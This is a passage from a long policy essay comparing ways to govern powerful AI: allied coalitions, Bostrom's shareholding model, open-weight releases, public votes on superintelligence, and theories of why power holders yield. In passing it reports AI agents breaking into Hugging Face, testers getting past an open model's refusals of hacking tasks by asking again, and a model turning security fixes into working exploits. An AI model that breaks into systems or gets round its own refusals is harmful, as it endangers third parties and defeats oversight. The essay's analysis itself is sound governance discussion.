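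### What governments have agreed so far

No government has proposed anything like a joint AGI project. In June, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind attended a private lunch with Trump and other leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, and suggested a US-led alliance to set rules for AI. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, reported that Canada welcomed the idea but that nothing binding followed.

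France led a broader effort in November, set out in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). Companies including Anthropic and OpenAI promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings, and shut down systems that go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists Canada, France, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain as signatories. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also lists Japan. Even counting Japan, no more than three of MacAskill's nine founders signed. The commitments are voluntary, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not join.

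Other cooperation among allies has also focused on rules and testing. Canada has suggested a "technology stability board" to regulate models internationally, according to BetaKit's *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* describes plans for Britain and Canada to exchange staff, coordinate evaluations and share sensitive information through Five Eyes channels. These arrangements would help a future coalition because officials would already know and trust one another, but they give neither country authority over an American model.

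In September, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) also describes a channel for safety matters. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks were meant to prevent misunderstandings, share good methods of testing models, keep human judgement in control and let each side alert the other to serious incidents, but he did not list sharing control of a system among their aims (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

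After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a vaguer account from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, in which Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Neither side has explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

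Even a vague understanding about weapons is useful and may make a later agreement easier. But three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent abroad. Trump also said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, so he is unlikely to let four other governments veto a model's release.

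MacAskill suggests that a small group of other democracies could form a coalition without waiting for the United States to act, then negotiate with it together. Eight countries that control essential parts of the chip industry can ask for more than any one of them alone. These countries would first need better information. Bello (2026), in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI*, points out that the most capable models are often unreleased, and argues that Canada and the European Union should jointly demand access to them. Developers could grant that access without giving up any control, and allied governments would learn how close the leading companies were to a system whose control would be worth sharing.

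## The case for spreading control through shareholding or many rival systems

Supporters of dispersed control want to prevent any company, state or alliance from holding all the power that very capable AI would bring. They would build on either share ownership or freely available models, both of which are already open to people with no say in the governments that might control AI. A Brazilian, for example, has no vote in American elections, and her country would not be among the nine founders of MacAskill's coalition, but she can buy shares in Anthropic, and she can download a capable AI model and run it without asking anyone.

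### Open global investment

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that private companies should build AGI and that people and governments worldwide should be able to own shares in them. By AGI he roughly means AI that could transform the economy and national security if fully deployed. He thinks the present system is already fairly close to this model, which he offers partly as a reason not to replace that system with nationalisation.

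His most detailed example is a single American company whose shares all carry a claim on the profits but have different numbers of votes. For illustration, he gives a Class A share one vote, a Class B share ten and a Class C share 1,000. Anyone could buy Class A. The company might sell the other classes only to citizens of countries that had agreed to rules on responsible AI, and might give some Class C shares to its founders. Foreign governments, even rivals of the United States, could also invest, up to a limit of perhaps 20% for any one country.

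The US government would regulate the company and could block a dangerous product or halt development until the company met safety standards. In return, the government would promise not to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes on it, or force foreigners to sell their shares. A project would therefore need the consent of both the company and the government.

The company would put some of its data centres abroad, where other governments could seize them if the United States broke its promise. Bostrom also suggests a kill switch for the American ones. A group of countries would each regularly send the data centres a signed message, and the machines would stop if too few arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, at least six countries would have to stay silent to shut the machines down.

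### Why rely on property law?

Bostrom trusts property law more than a new institution because people already know how it works and expect others to respect it. An agency created for AGI might face its first serious test during an intelligence explosion.

He also expects shareholders to defend their investment. Companies that build expensive infrastructure in unstable countries sometimes bring in prominent local families as investors, because a government is less likely to seize something its own elite partly owns. An AGI company would need influential investors more than an arms manufacturer does. Arms manufacturers protect themselves partly by putting factories in politically important districts, but an AGI company would employ few people and might be blamed for putting others out of work.

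American history gives this argument some support. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in 1944 that their countries would continue full cooperation on atomic energy after the war, but Congress cut Britain off in 1946. Even when a treaty has been ratified, American courts follow a conflicting law if Congress passes it later. Property has stronger protection, because even foreign shareholders can sue for fair payment under the Fifth Amendment if the government takes their property.

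But the amendment protects the value of a share better than it protects the vote. If Congress nationalised the company and paid a fair price, the Brazilian shareholder would be compensated but would no longer have a say in how the company is run. That loss is tolerable when a state takes a railway, but much less so when the company is about to become more powerful than most governments.

### The inequality comparison

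Bostrom uses the Gini coefficient to challenge the common assumption that a government project would be fairer than a private company. The coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. It is calculated from a curve showing the share of the total held by the poorest 10% of people, the poorest 20%, and so on. If B is the area under this curve, the coefficient is 1 − 2B.

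Suppose the United States nationalised AGI and every American had an equal share in controlling it. Americans are 4.2% of humanity, so the curve would stay at zero for the first 95.8% of people and then rise in a straight line to 1. The area under it is a triangle:

B = ½ × 0.042 × 1 = 0.021

G = 1 − 2 × 0.021 = 0.958, or about 0.96

Bostrom estimates that the Gini coefficient for world stock ownership is between 0.90 and 0.92. By this estimate, an American state project would be more unequal than a company that anyone could invest in.

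The stock figure, however, is an educated guess. He starts from a measured Gini coefficient of 0.889 for all wealth and raises it because shares are more concentrated than other wealth. His estimate may still be too low, because most people own no shares. If a fraction f of humanity owns shares, and the Gini coefficient among those owners is g, the coefficient for everyone is 1 − f(1 − g). If, plausibly, a quarter of humanity owns shares and the coefficient among them is 0.8, the coefficient for everyone is 0.95, which would leave almost no difference between the two models.

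The measure also favors populous countries. China has about 17% of the world's people, so a Chinese state project would score about 0.83 on the same assumption of equal shares, much better than the stock market. This doesn't show that the Communist Party would share control more widely than Bostrom's company, because the score depends on that assumption, which Bostrom calls optimistic in the American case.

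The most important omission is the difference between owning shares and having votes. In Bostrom's illustration, each Class C share has 1,000 times as many votes as a Class A share, so if 1% of the company's shares were Class C and the rest Class A, the Class C holders would have 91% of the votes. If a handful of founders held the Class C shares and the rest were distributed according to his estimate for world stock, the Gini coefficient for votes would be about 0.99. Bostrom says that ideally both votes and profits should be widely spread, but the model doesn't guarantee this. At Anthropic, where seven founders hold about 61% of the general vote, the same method gives a coefficient of at least 0.96, no better than his figure for nationalisation.

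Ordinary companies have a milder version of this problem. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, which invest other people's savings, together control about 25% of the votes in America's 500 largest listed companies. Bostrom compares such fund managers to elected representatives. Savers can move their money, but they can't vote out BlackRock's chief executive.

A fair comparison would apply the same test to nationalisation, where a president would give the orders rather than 340 million Americans. Bostrom's calculation shows that a national project excludes nearly everyone on Earth, but not that shareholders would have much control over the alternative.

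### Wealth, windfalls and broken promises

One objection to selling control is that rich people can buy more of it. Bostrom accepts that people in poor countries would have very little influence, and asks what realistic alternative would give them more. Their governments, charities or religious organisations could also buy shares on their behalf. This is a good reply to someone who prefers an American state project, but it is weak against the view that wealth should not confer any right to rule.

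Taxes on the company's profits would spread the money more widely. In a sufficiently rich future, even a small stake might be enough. Bostrom calculates that if someone with 1,000 galaxies gave away one of them, each person now alive could have ten solar systems. He doubts that this would reassure many people beforehand. Receiving wealth this way also wouldn't give them any say in what the company did.

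Early investors would make very large gains. The cryptographer Wei Dai has said that he declined an invitation to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, because he did not want to contribute to the risk of human extinction. At its offer price in November, the company was worth about 1,500 times as much. *Open Global Investment comparisons and critique* summarises his objection that the model rewards founders and early backers for making the world more dangerous. Bostrom replies that these people followed the rules of the time, and that retroactive financial punishment might be a mistake. He would accept higher taxes on them, so long as the rates did not approach 100%. Such taxes would take some of the money but leave the founders with their votes, which seem to me the larger part of what they gain.

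The host government might also break its promise. Bostrom answers that investors still buy American bonds, which suggests they trust the country's financial commitments. Events in 2026 partly support this, since the public invested heavily in Anthropic only months after the Pentagon threatened to compel it. But the June order cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models without taking anyone's property, so a foreign shareholder would have kept her shares and lost access like everyone else. Bostrom foresees restrictions like this, and expects countries such as China to keep building their own systems partly because of them.

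Bostrom also concedes that if AI advanced very fast, regulation could not keep up, and much would depend on the values and competence of whoever held the key positions. Shareholders, who usually vote once a year, would have even less influence than regulators. He presents the model as an arrangement for the period before superintelligence and hopes people will find something better by then.

When the paper came out, Mowshowitz compared its conditions with reality in *AI #132 Part 2*. He agreed that companies were building AI and that at least Google's shares were widely held, but he found neither the stronger corporate governance nor the government framework. Anthropic's listing has since made ownership more open. The White House Accord is voluntary, so the regulatory half of the model is still mostly missing.

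### Many systems in many hands

Shareholders own part of a system that somebody else runs. Supporters of open models would rather people had systems of their own.

The best argument for many rival systems is that AI is most dangerous to everyone else when only one group has it. If hundreds of companies, universities and governments had systems of similar ability, anyone who tried to seize power with AI would face opponents who also had it. Competition between a few closed developers gives some of this protection, but one government can give orders to all the developers in its country. It can't recall a model that people around the world have already downloaded. The American order would not have affected a German hospital that was running a downloaded model on 12 June.

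*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists other benefits of open-weight models. Users can keep their data private, adapt the model to their own work, and rely on it without worrying that a provider will change or withdraw it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Its licence keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. East African farmers diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that works on their phones without a signal. Large companies had little reason to serve either group.

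Downloading a model does not make its user fully independent. None of the 16 notable open releases that Mozilla examined included the full recipe for the training data, so users can run and alter these models but cannot rebuild them. Developers can also stop releasing their best models. Epoch AI lists one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models as downloadable, but Alibaba offers the larger Qwen3-Max only through its own servers. Users with the same weights may also have very different amounts of computing power, and a company that can run a million copies of a model has a large advantage over a university that can run ten.

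### Misuse and racing

Nobody can take back an openly released model that turns out to be dangerous. The developer of a closed model can watch for abuse, ban users and repair its safeguards. AISI points out that open release permanently removes these options, because anyone can strip out the safeguards and run the model in private. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers usually got past the refusal by asking a few more times.

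Software developers often publish the code for a security fix before the update reaches users, which gives attackers a chance to work out the flaw from the fix. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3, another open Chinese model, has already turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks on six releases, each for about $1,000. The attacks needed only one click from the victim.

Open models can help defenders too. Hugging Face used an earlier version, GLM-5.2, to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both are probably right about software,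 because defenders with good AI can find flaws and write fixes but often take months to install them. Papadatos has a much stronger case on biological weapons, because human immune systems can't be patched the way software can.

Having many rivals also makes it harder to slow down, since a developer with a four-month lead would lose it by spending six months fixing a dangerous system. Bostrom therefore takes no position on whether one AGI company or several would be better. Competition is good if AGI is an ordinary technology, but dangerous if building it safely requires someone to pause.

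Washington has so far left open models largely alone. According to Mozilla, it debated a ban this summer and declined it.

### How far open models trail

Researchers usually measure how far an open model lags behind closed ones by finding how much earlier a closed model reached the same test score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the newest figures. It put Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, about three months behind on 3 December, and Amazon's Ergo nearly six months behind.

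| Date | What the researchers compared | Lag of open models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General capability index | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | General capability index | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| July 2026 | Hacking tests | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| September 2026 | Length of task that models can complete | About 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| October 2026 | Hacking index | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
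| December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro against earlier closed models | 93 days | Raschka |

The tests differ too much for the table to show a trend. On hacking, AISI found that open models were six to ten months behind closed ones for most of 2025, and that the gap had since narrowed. But it warned that this did not mean open models would soon match the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

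Open models may be further behind than most of these figures suggest. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones, which developers cannot train for, and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may arise because some of the outside companies that host open models for private testing run the models badly.

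The Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in November that the gap between Chinese and Western models could grow to nine months. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on one index, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47. American restrictions have made it harder for Chinese developers to rent advanced chips, and American companies are getting better at preventing distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that they owe their progress to distillation.

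If open models do depend on distillation, they are a weaker check on the leading companies than a four-month lag suggests, because a follower can learn only from a model it can query. If a company kept its best system for internal use, as the director does in Forethought's coup scenario, its imitators could not copy that system.

A short lag between closed and downloadable models means that no company is far ahead of what everyone else can have, but it also gives hospitals and power companies only a few months to prepare before anyone can download a model with the hacking abilities of today's best closed ones.

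### Where shareholding and open release conflict

Bostrom's single company needs protection from the rivals that supporters of open models want. He suggests that governments could help it stay ahead by restricting competitors' access to chips, letting it buy those competitors, or refusing to license anyone else. A version with several companies avoids the need for this protection, but only if they keep their models closed enough to sell.

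Free models threaten investors' profits. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding jobs that produced Anthropic's revenue. If customers can get nearly the same work done for much less, shares in a closed developer become a poor way to distribute the gains from AI. Customers would receive those gains as lower prices, which may well be fairer. But Bostrom's model also relies on shareholders having a lot of money to protect.

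Wide shareholding could turn people against open release. If pension funds and governments around the world owned large stakes in a few closed companies, they would have a reason to lobby for a ban on the free models that compete with them. Bostrom notes that investors can hedge by buying shares in every leading developer. However, owners who profit whichever company wins have less reason to want the companies to compete hard.

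Bostrom wants the host government to be able to stop a dangerous product, but open release takes that power away from every government, good or bad. People who mainly fear a dictator will see this as an advantage, unlike those who mainly fear a home-made virus.

A workable compromise would be to decide which models' weights to release based on how dangerous and how old the models are. Developers would publish models that testers had found harmless, and keep the most dangerous ones closed while defenders used them to repair software. They would release those later, or never if no defence existed. Most people would then have good AI of their own, and investors could still profit from the newest systems. But a few companies would hold the newest systems, the ones that could give somebody power over everyone else, so a government or another outside body would still need to watch those companies.

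## The case for asking the public first

People who want companies, governments, coalitions or shareholders to control a powerful AI system mostly assume that somebody will build it. A fifth view is that the public should first decide whether anyone may build it. In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, Torres (2026) accuses AI companies of deploying extremely dangerous technologies "without the consent of the people".

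Suppose a surgeon asks a patient which arm she wants the drip in and what music she prefers, then operates without asking whether she wants the operation. The patient has made several choices without consenting to the operation. Supporters of a prior public decision think consultation about AI is similar. A company can ask people how its model should discuss religion, and take their answers seriously, without finding out whether they want to live under whoever controls it.

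The public also has the most leverage before the system exists, because developers still need land, electricity, workers and customers, and politicians need votes. If AI later does the work of soldiers and officials, people who object may have no way to make anyone listen. Voters can reverse a refusal at a later election, but they may not be able to undo an approval once someone has used the system to secure power.

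Even an elected government may not be entitled to decide this alone. In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke argued that the people authorise a legislature "only to make laws, and not to make legislators", so it cannot hand its power to anyone else. On that view, a parliament that approved a system capable of governing in its place would be giving away power that belonged to the voters.

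One objection is that refusing to build superintelligence also affects people who never agreed to the refusal. Someone with an incurable cancer might reasonably want superintelligence soon. Nobody held a vote on electricity or the internet, either. But electricity did not let its inventors rule everyone else, and researchers could keep using narrower AI to look for cures during a ban. If that research were too slow to save the cancer patient, she would have a real complaint. She should have a vote, as should the people who fear losing their say in government.

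### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known demand for public consent is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". Because both conditions must be met, the public could refuse a system even if every scientist considered it safe.

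The signatories of a statement calling for a ban on AI superintelligence include the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). They also include five Nobel laureates and the world's two most cited scientists, according to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. More than 71,000 people have signed the statement, about 5,000 of them through a parallel petition.

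The signatories are an unusually broad group, but people who choose to sign a petition cannot consent or refuse for everyone else. The institute's polling is better evidence of what the public wants. It found 64% agreement with the statement's position and 5% support for the status quo, as Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. However, the institute was campaigning for one of the answers, and respondents had not heard both sides at length before answering.

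The statement does not define "strong public buy-in". It doesn't say what percentage of the public must agree, which country's public counts, or who would judge whether the condition has been met. This vagueness probably made it easier for people as different as Bannon and Prince Harry to sign, but a law would need to settle all three points.

### Bills in Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed two bills to stop construction. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which he introduced in the U.S. Senate in March, would halt new data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI. The second, which he and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September, targets the AI systems themselves.

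Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty". The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI.

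The ban's scope is unclear. According to the sponsors' summary, it would cover any system that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Read literally, that might include some systems already on sale. The bill also gives the public a different role than the statement does. Legislators would impose the ban, and voters who later wanted superintelligence would have to persuade Congress to repeal it.

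President Trump opposes all this. He told the United Nations in September, "We will only encourage superintelligence," according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He seemed to be using the word to mean AI in general, though. Two months later, Sanders urged the incoming Democratic majority to pass the ban, and Representative Yassamin Ansari said it could not wait until 2027.

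The November midterm elections gave supporters of a ban more allies in Congress, but probably not enough to override a veto. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the Democrats at 259 or more seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. An override takes two thirds of each chamber, so even if every Democrat supported a ban, they would need about 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

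### How the public could decide

An ordinary law is the simplest method, because legislatures already exist and courts enforce what they pass. Its weakness is that people choose a candidate based on dozens of issues, so someone who voted for a Democrat because of electricity bills has not necessarily voted to ban superintelligence.

A government can ask the public directly by holding a referendum. Austria finished building a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf before it asked voters, in November 1978, whether to switch it on. They refused by 50.5% to 49.5%, and the plant never opened. Austria had already paid for it, which is one reason to hold the vote before construction. Another reason applies particularly to AI, because somebody could steal a finished model or run it in secret, whereas an unused power station is fairly harmless.

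The US Constitution has no procedure for a national referendum, but many states, including California, let citizens put laws on the ballot. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, so a law passed there could reach most of the leading developers, although they might respond by training their models elsewhere.

Americans have already held binding votes on the data centres that AI needs. On 3 November voters in ten states considered 41 local measures on them and favoured new limits or requirements in 40, according to the National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*. WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) reports that the city of Trenton banned new data centres above 25 megawatts with 80% of the vote. A campaign group cited in Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) says the technology industry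 and its allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1 nationwide, and if that is roughly right, the side that spends more does not always win such votes.

These results are weaker evidence about superintelligence. Ohio's voters worried mainly about electricity bills, noise, pollution and water, and developers can look for another town. Projects that already have permits will largely go ahead. But a Kansas measure offers a useful model. According to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), the measure bans for ten years any data centre that uses more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it. Requiring a public vote to reverse a national ban on superintelligence could likewise give "strong public buy-in" a definite meaning.

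Most people have too little time to study AI before voting. A citizens' assembly addresses this by giving a small group, chosen by lot, the funding to hear experts on each side and make a recommendation. Ireland used an assembly to give the public a considered opinion before a referendum, in which voters had the final say. In 2017 an assembly of 99 citizens and a judge voted to recommend legalising abortion, and the following year 66.4% of voters approved a referendum that made this possible.

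### What companies and governments have asked

The journalist Garrison Lovely, who writes Obsolete, argues that AI companies ask people how to adjust their AI systems but never whether those systems should exist. He calls these exercises little more than "market research", because each company decides whether to use the answers. He doubts that any country's public would choose to build a technology designed to replace its labour. That is a prediction, and by his own reasoning he would have to accept a fair vote that went the other way.

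His main example is an experiment that Anthropic ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe how 1,002 American adults helped to write a constitution for a chatbot:

1. A survey company recruited people to match the adult population by age, gender, income and geography. The organisers invited only those who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because people in earlier trials had been confused.
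2. Participants voted on short statements about how the AI should behave. After 30 votes they could add their own. They cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after the organisers removed duplicates and anything irrelevant, offensive or technically impossible.
3. Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted. For each statement, the researchers multiplied the estimated share of one group that agreed by the share of the other. The cut-off was about 0.723, so a statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other would have scored 0.72 and narrowly missed.
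4. The researchers merged similar statements, reworded them as instructions, and trained a small model on the result. They trained a second model in the same way on Anthropic's own constitution.

The scoring method protects minorities, but it also removes the subjects people disagree about most, including questions a legislature has to decide. For example, a statement that put the common good before individual rights failed, and so did one that put individual liberty first.

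About half the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's, but the public's put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. The model trained on the public's constitution did as well in mathematics and general knowledge as the one trained on Anthropic's. It showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, most clearly for disability and physical appearance. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists think the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

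The public's model also declined more political questions, and its answers were two to three percentage points less representative of American opinion across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues found a barely statistically significant difference in harmlessness between the models, while Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* reports no significant difference. None of the tests directly measured how well either model followed its constitution.

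So ordinary people can help write rules for a model without making it less capable. But the organisers assumed the chatbot would exist when they asked participants to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Anthropic trained only test models on the results. It later added one principle from the research, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3.

OpenAI began its own programme in May 2023, offering ten grants of $100,000 to teams that would test democratic ways of setting rules for AI. Nearly 1,000 applied. The winners included the Meaning Alignment Institute, which asked 500 Americans what values ChatGPT should draw on in three difficult conversations, one of them with a girl considering an abortion. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) reports that 89% of participants felt well represented. In August 2025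 OpenAI published a survey in which more than 1,000 people around the world ranked possible answers from its models. OpenAI changed parts of its model specification in response, but it decided which changes to make.

Governments have asked the public broader questions. California opened an online consultation on AI to every resident in May 2026. Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) says participants most strongly supported holding companies accountable for harm, limiting AI's use of resources, and setting rules for its safe use. In Europe, about 150 people chosen by lot met three times over three months and gave the European Commission 23 recommendations on strengthening democracy, with AI as one of several topics, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*.

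| Exercise | Who chose the question | Who took part | Did the result bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitution for Claude, 2023 | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project | 1,002 US adults who knew something about AI | No |
| OpenAI's grants, 2023 | OpenAI set the theme and ten teams chose the details | Volunteers and survey panels | No |
| OpenAI's survey, 2025 | OpenAI | More than 1,000 people worldwide | No |
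| California's consultation, 2026 | The state government | Any resident who wanted to | No |
| European panel, 2026 | The European Commission | About 150 people chosen by lot | No |
| Data-centre votes, 2026 | Residents, in more than half the cases | Local voters | Yes, within each locality |

Lovely is right about the company exercises. *Living constitutions* (2026) uses Sherry Arnstein's 1969 ladder of citizen participation, which classes consultation as tokenism if those in power don't have to act on it. The paper proposes that a deliberative body with delegated authority should write an AI's constitution, with many more people contributing to its work. That could give the public considerable power, because Anthropic calls Claude's current constitution the "final authority" on how the model should behave. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* reports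 that experts in law, psychology and philosophy helped with the 2026 text. A public body could replace those advisers, but it would have authority only if Anthropic could not rewrite the text afterwards. Even then, it would be deciding how to run a system that already exists.

### Speed, rivals and the rest of the world

Dario Amodei suggested in February that representative governments might eventually contribute to Claude's constitution, but added, "I wouldn't do this today because the legislative process is so slow." That is a fair objection to detailed rules, since developers might release several new models in the three months the European panel took. But a ban on crossing a particular threshold doesn't need an update with every release. Congress can also act quickly. In 2008 it approved a $700 billion bank rescue within two weeks. The Sanders bill would pause development before the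 detailed rules are written, which is sensible if time is short.

The objection about foreign rivals is harder to answer. Americans might end up living under a system they had refused to build and could no longer influence if they voted to stop and China continued. The United States could probably use its lead of a few months to pause and hold a vote, but it could not safely ban superintelligence forever on its own.

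Supporters reply that a vote could make an international agreement easier to reach. The Sanders bill would direct the government to seek one and to use export controls against countries that kept going. Some AI company leaders say they would accept a joint slowdown. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Demis Hassabis said in January that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies had also paused, and Amodei said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" if other countries slowed down too. These promises are easy to make while nobody else has stopped. A referendum could test them by asking voters to approve a ban that would take effect only when China accepted the same limits and inspectors could verify compliance.

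An American vote would still leave out most of humanity, which matters much more if Americans vote yes. Approval could put Indians and Brazilians under a power they never had a chance to reject. If Americans refused, medicines that Indians and Brazilians wanted might be delayed, but they would remain free to make their own decision. A country's voters can therefore reasonably refuse on their own, but they need the agreement of people in other countries before they go ahead.

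No institution can collect that agreement today. The Citizens' Track on AI campaign wants to make community assemblies and global citizen deliberation a central part of international AI governance. An assembly of 1,000 people chosen by lot from the whole world would include about 42 Americans and more than 170 Indians. Its opinion would carry some moral weight, but governments could ignore it, and many members would come from countries where criticising the government is dangerous. Austria's voters had a similar problem on a smaller scale. They kept their own nuclear plant closed, but in 2000 the Czech Republic started one at Temelín, near the Austrian border, despite their protests.

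## What would make a holder of AI power hand it over

All five positions rely on the holder of a powerful AI system to give it up when the rules require it. Anthropic's founders would have to let their special share lapse, an American president would have to leave after losing an election, and the United States would have to renegotiate the coalition's treaty at its deadline. A holder whose system could outmatch the police and the army might refuse, so it would need a reason of its own to obey.

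Democracies have long had a version of this problem, and political scientists have tried to explain why presidents who command armies leave office when they lose elections.

### Why losers usually leave

In his 1999 essay *Minimalist Conception of Democracy*, the political scientist Adam Przeworski imagines a country that chooses its government by tossing a coin. The winner takes most of what the state offers for one term, then has to toss the coin again. The loser would gain more today by rebelling, but may gain more in the long run by waiting, if the prize and the later chances of winning it are large enough. The winner makes a similar calculation about whether to hold the next toss. If both prefer to continue, the system lasts without anyone enforcing it, even if neither side is especially honourable.

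Przeworski thinks that in real elections, each side can also infer from the vote count roughly who would win a fight. That works only while people are about equally dangerous, and he points out that votes stop measuring force once war becomes professional and technical. AI-controlled weapons could weaken the link so much that a leader with a tenth of the vote might win a fight easily.

Przeworski (2005), in *Democracy as an equilibrium*, found that no democracy had yet fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1976. He argues that this is because people in rich countries have too much at stake to turn against democracy. If AI makes everyone richer, that should help democracies survive. But he also found that democracies fell more often when one party held over two thirds of the seats in the legislature, and AI could make a country rich while leaving one group dominant.

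In *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, Fearon (2006) puts the argument into a formula. If a fight would destroy a share α of what the parties are fighting over, and one party would win it with probability q, both sides will accept elections only if that party's chance of winning them is between (1 − α)q and (1 − α)q + α. For example, if a fight would destroy a fifth of the prize and the party would win it 90% of the time, the range is 72% to 92%. Below that range the party would rather fight, and above it the other side would. The width of the range is α, the share a fight would destroy, so a party that could disarm everyone else without bloodshed would accept elections only if it expected to win them as often as it would win a fight.

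Fearon thinks this explains too little, because a coin toss would work as well as an election. In his own account, citizens can remove a ruler only if enough of them act together, and each sees only a small part of what the ruler does. A fixed election date gives them all the same signal. If the ruler cancels the vote, everyone knows at once that it is time to resist, and knows that everyone else knows. Weingast's *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997) had likewise treated the protection of rights as a problem of coordination among citizens. Such coordination is weakest against a ruler who moves gradually, banning one opponent and buying one newspaper at a time, because no single step is a clear signal to act.

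The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that an elite afraid of revolution can promise to share its wealth, but has no reason to keep the promise once the threat has passed (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2024). Their paper *A Theory of Political Transitions* argues that extending the vote solves this problem because it changes who makes later decisions.

In the academy's simplified version of their model, people can earn A in the open economy, where the elite can tax everything, or a smaller amount B in a hidden economy, where the elite can take only a share θ. They therefore work in the hidden economy and keep (1 − θ)B. A revolution always succeeds but leaves only a share μ of the economy intact, so people revolt if μ is greater than (1 − θ)B/A. If B is 60% of A and the elite can take half of it, people revolt whenever more than 30% of the economy would survive. The elite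 anticipates this and shares power to prevent a revolution. AI soldiers would undermine the assumption that revolutions always succeed, and therefore the elite's reason to share power.

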